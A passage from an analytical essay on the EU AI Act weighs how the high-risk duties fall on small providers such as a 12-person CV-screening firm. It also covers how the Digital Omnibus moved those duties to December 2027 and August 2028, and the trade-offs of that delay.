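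However, a small company's software can do as much harm as a large one's. Suppose the CV-screening company has 200 customers, and each receives 5,000 applications a year. Its 12 employees would then influence the outcome of a million applications a year. If the scores are biased against women, a rejected applicant is harmed as much as she would be by a large company's software. A large employer that buys the software would probably also insist on the full documentation, even if the law allowed less.

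The precedent of the Digital Services Act supports this reply, because its top tier is based on the number of users, not staff. Tiers based on how many people a system affects would answer most of the objection and still help a startup with three pilot customers. They would be harder to run, since a provider may not know how many applications its customers process. A system that affects few people can also be dangerous, such as a medical system used on 50 patients. The EU has so far chosen the cautious option of making quality management proportionate to a provider's size while requiring every provider to keep the rigour and level of protection that the Act demands.

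### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The adopted Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were ready, and no later than those two dates. Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead, as the EEAS reported in *Artificial Intelligence*.

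The European DIGITAL SME Alliance was among those who argued for a delay. The case is especially strong for small firms. A large company that misreads a vague requirement can redo the work, but a company of 12 may only be able to afford to do it once. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason for the new dates: companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. Danish Standards runs the secretariat of JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, so it has an interest in blaming the original deadlines, but lawmakers agreed.

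But the delay means that people who apply for jobs or loans must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Data protection and equality law still cover them, but those laws don't require a provider to test its software for bias before selling it. The wait can be even longer, because a system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly (Article 111), so a company can gain by launching early. The delay also doesn't help firms such as Empion, which used scarce staff time to prepare for the original date and now compete with firms that didn't.

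The delay helps small companies only if the missing standards and sandboxes are ready in time. If each standard takes 6 to 12 months to implement, a company that has to comply by 2 December 2027 would want the finished standards between December 2026 and June 2027. Sandboxes need not open until 2 August 2027, four months before the duties begin. This is better than the original timetable, which set the same date for both, but a company that enters a new sandbox that August may still be testing when the deadline passes. The dates are now fixed, so they won't change if another standard is late unless lawmakers amend the Act again.

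Beyond the dates, the Omnibus made smaller changes that a 12-person company would notice. Employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, only to take measures that support it. Providers still have to register a tool that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk class, such as one that only reformats CVs, but they can submit less information. Providers may also use sensitive data to look for bias before the high-risk duties start, so the CV-screening company can already check its scores for ethnic bias. The conditions remain strict. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

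In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. This is mostly right for the CV-screening company. Its duties on risk management, data, logging and human oversight have not changed, and the simpler quality management depends on guidelines still to come. It is less true of machinery makers, whose AI requirements will now come through the EU's machinery law. That helps large companies such as the forklift maker Jungheinrich.

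Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. Both complaints can be fair, since a delay postpones protection for the public and leaves a small provider with almost the same work once it ends.
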